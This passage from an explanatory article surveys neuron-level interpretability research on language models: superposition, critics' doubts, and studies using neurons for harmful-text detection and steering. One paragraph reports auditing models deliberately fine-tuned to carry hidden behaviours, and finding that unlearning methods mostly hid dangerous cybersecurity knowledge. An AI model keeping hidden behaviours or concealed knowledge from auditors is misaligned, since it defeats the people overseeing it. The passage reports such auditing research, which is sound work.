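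Even if single neurons are readable, there could still be superposition elsewhere in the model. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) expects it in the residual stream, where the need to save space is much greater, but not in the neurons, partly because having it everywhere would create too much interference. In the small Llama model, all 458,752 neurons write to a residual stream with 4,096 dimensions, or 112 neurons per dimension, so most of their outgoing vectors have to overlap. If Linsefors is right, researchers could read the neurons directly and still need something like an SAE for the residual stream.

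### From neurons to behaviour

The critics quoted in the press mostly doubted that the findings would help people understand whole models. *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), a news summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, gives three of their views. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objected that it gives the public an unrealistic picture of the field, and estimated that researchers understand less than 0.01 per cent of the best models. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind found the work interesting but did not think it significantly changed the overall picture.

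Potts's first point was fairer in October, before the companion study supplied measurements. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90 per cent can both be right, though they seem incompatible. A list of what each neuron responds to doesn't explain how neurons work together. Cammarata agrees that some people have taken his claims too far, and that it is still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

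Shone and Dunlap provide the best evidence so far on how neurons produce behaviour. They usually had to change many neurons to make a model get a fact wrong. Most of these neurons represented concepts related to the fact, so the fact was spread out but still readable. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to trace a fact by hand, though recalling a fact is much simpler than carrying out a long plan.

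Shone and Dunlap (2026) also tested neurons on practical tasks in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*. They chose neurons based on what activates them and what effects they have, using an agent or a simple similarity search. The chosen neurons generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. For steering, the neurons' outgoing vectors worked about as well as directions from trained methods.

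Comparing models before and after fine-tuning (extra training that gives a model a new skill or habit) was more revealing. Shone and Dunlap studied models that researchers had fine-tuned to have hidden behaviours, and the neurons helped an auditor find these behaviours. Shone and Dunlap also examined models that had supposedly unlearned dangerous knowledge about cybersecurity. Most of the unlearning methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the neurons helped explain how. These results matter more than another high description score because they concern something a person would want to know about a model's behaviour.

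Studying units one at a time can miss structure that spans several of them. For the character counter in Claude 3.5 Haiku, reading examples for each feature separately did not reveal the curve that the features formed together. Better descriptions would have given the researchers a better starting point, but they would still have had to work out how the features were related.
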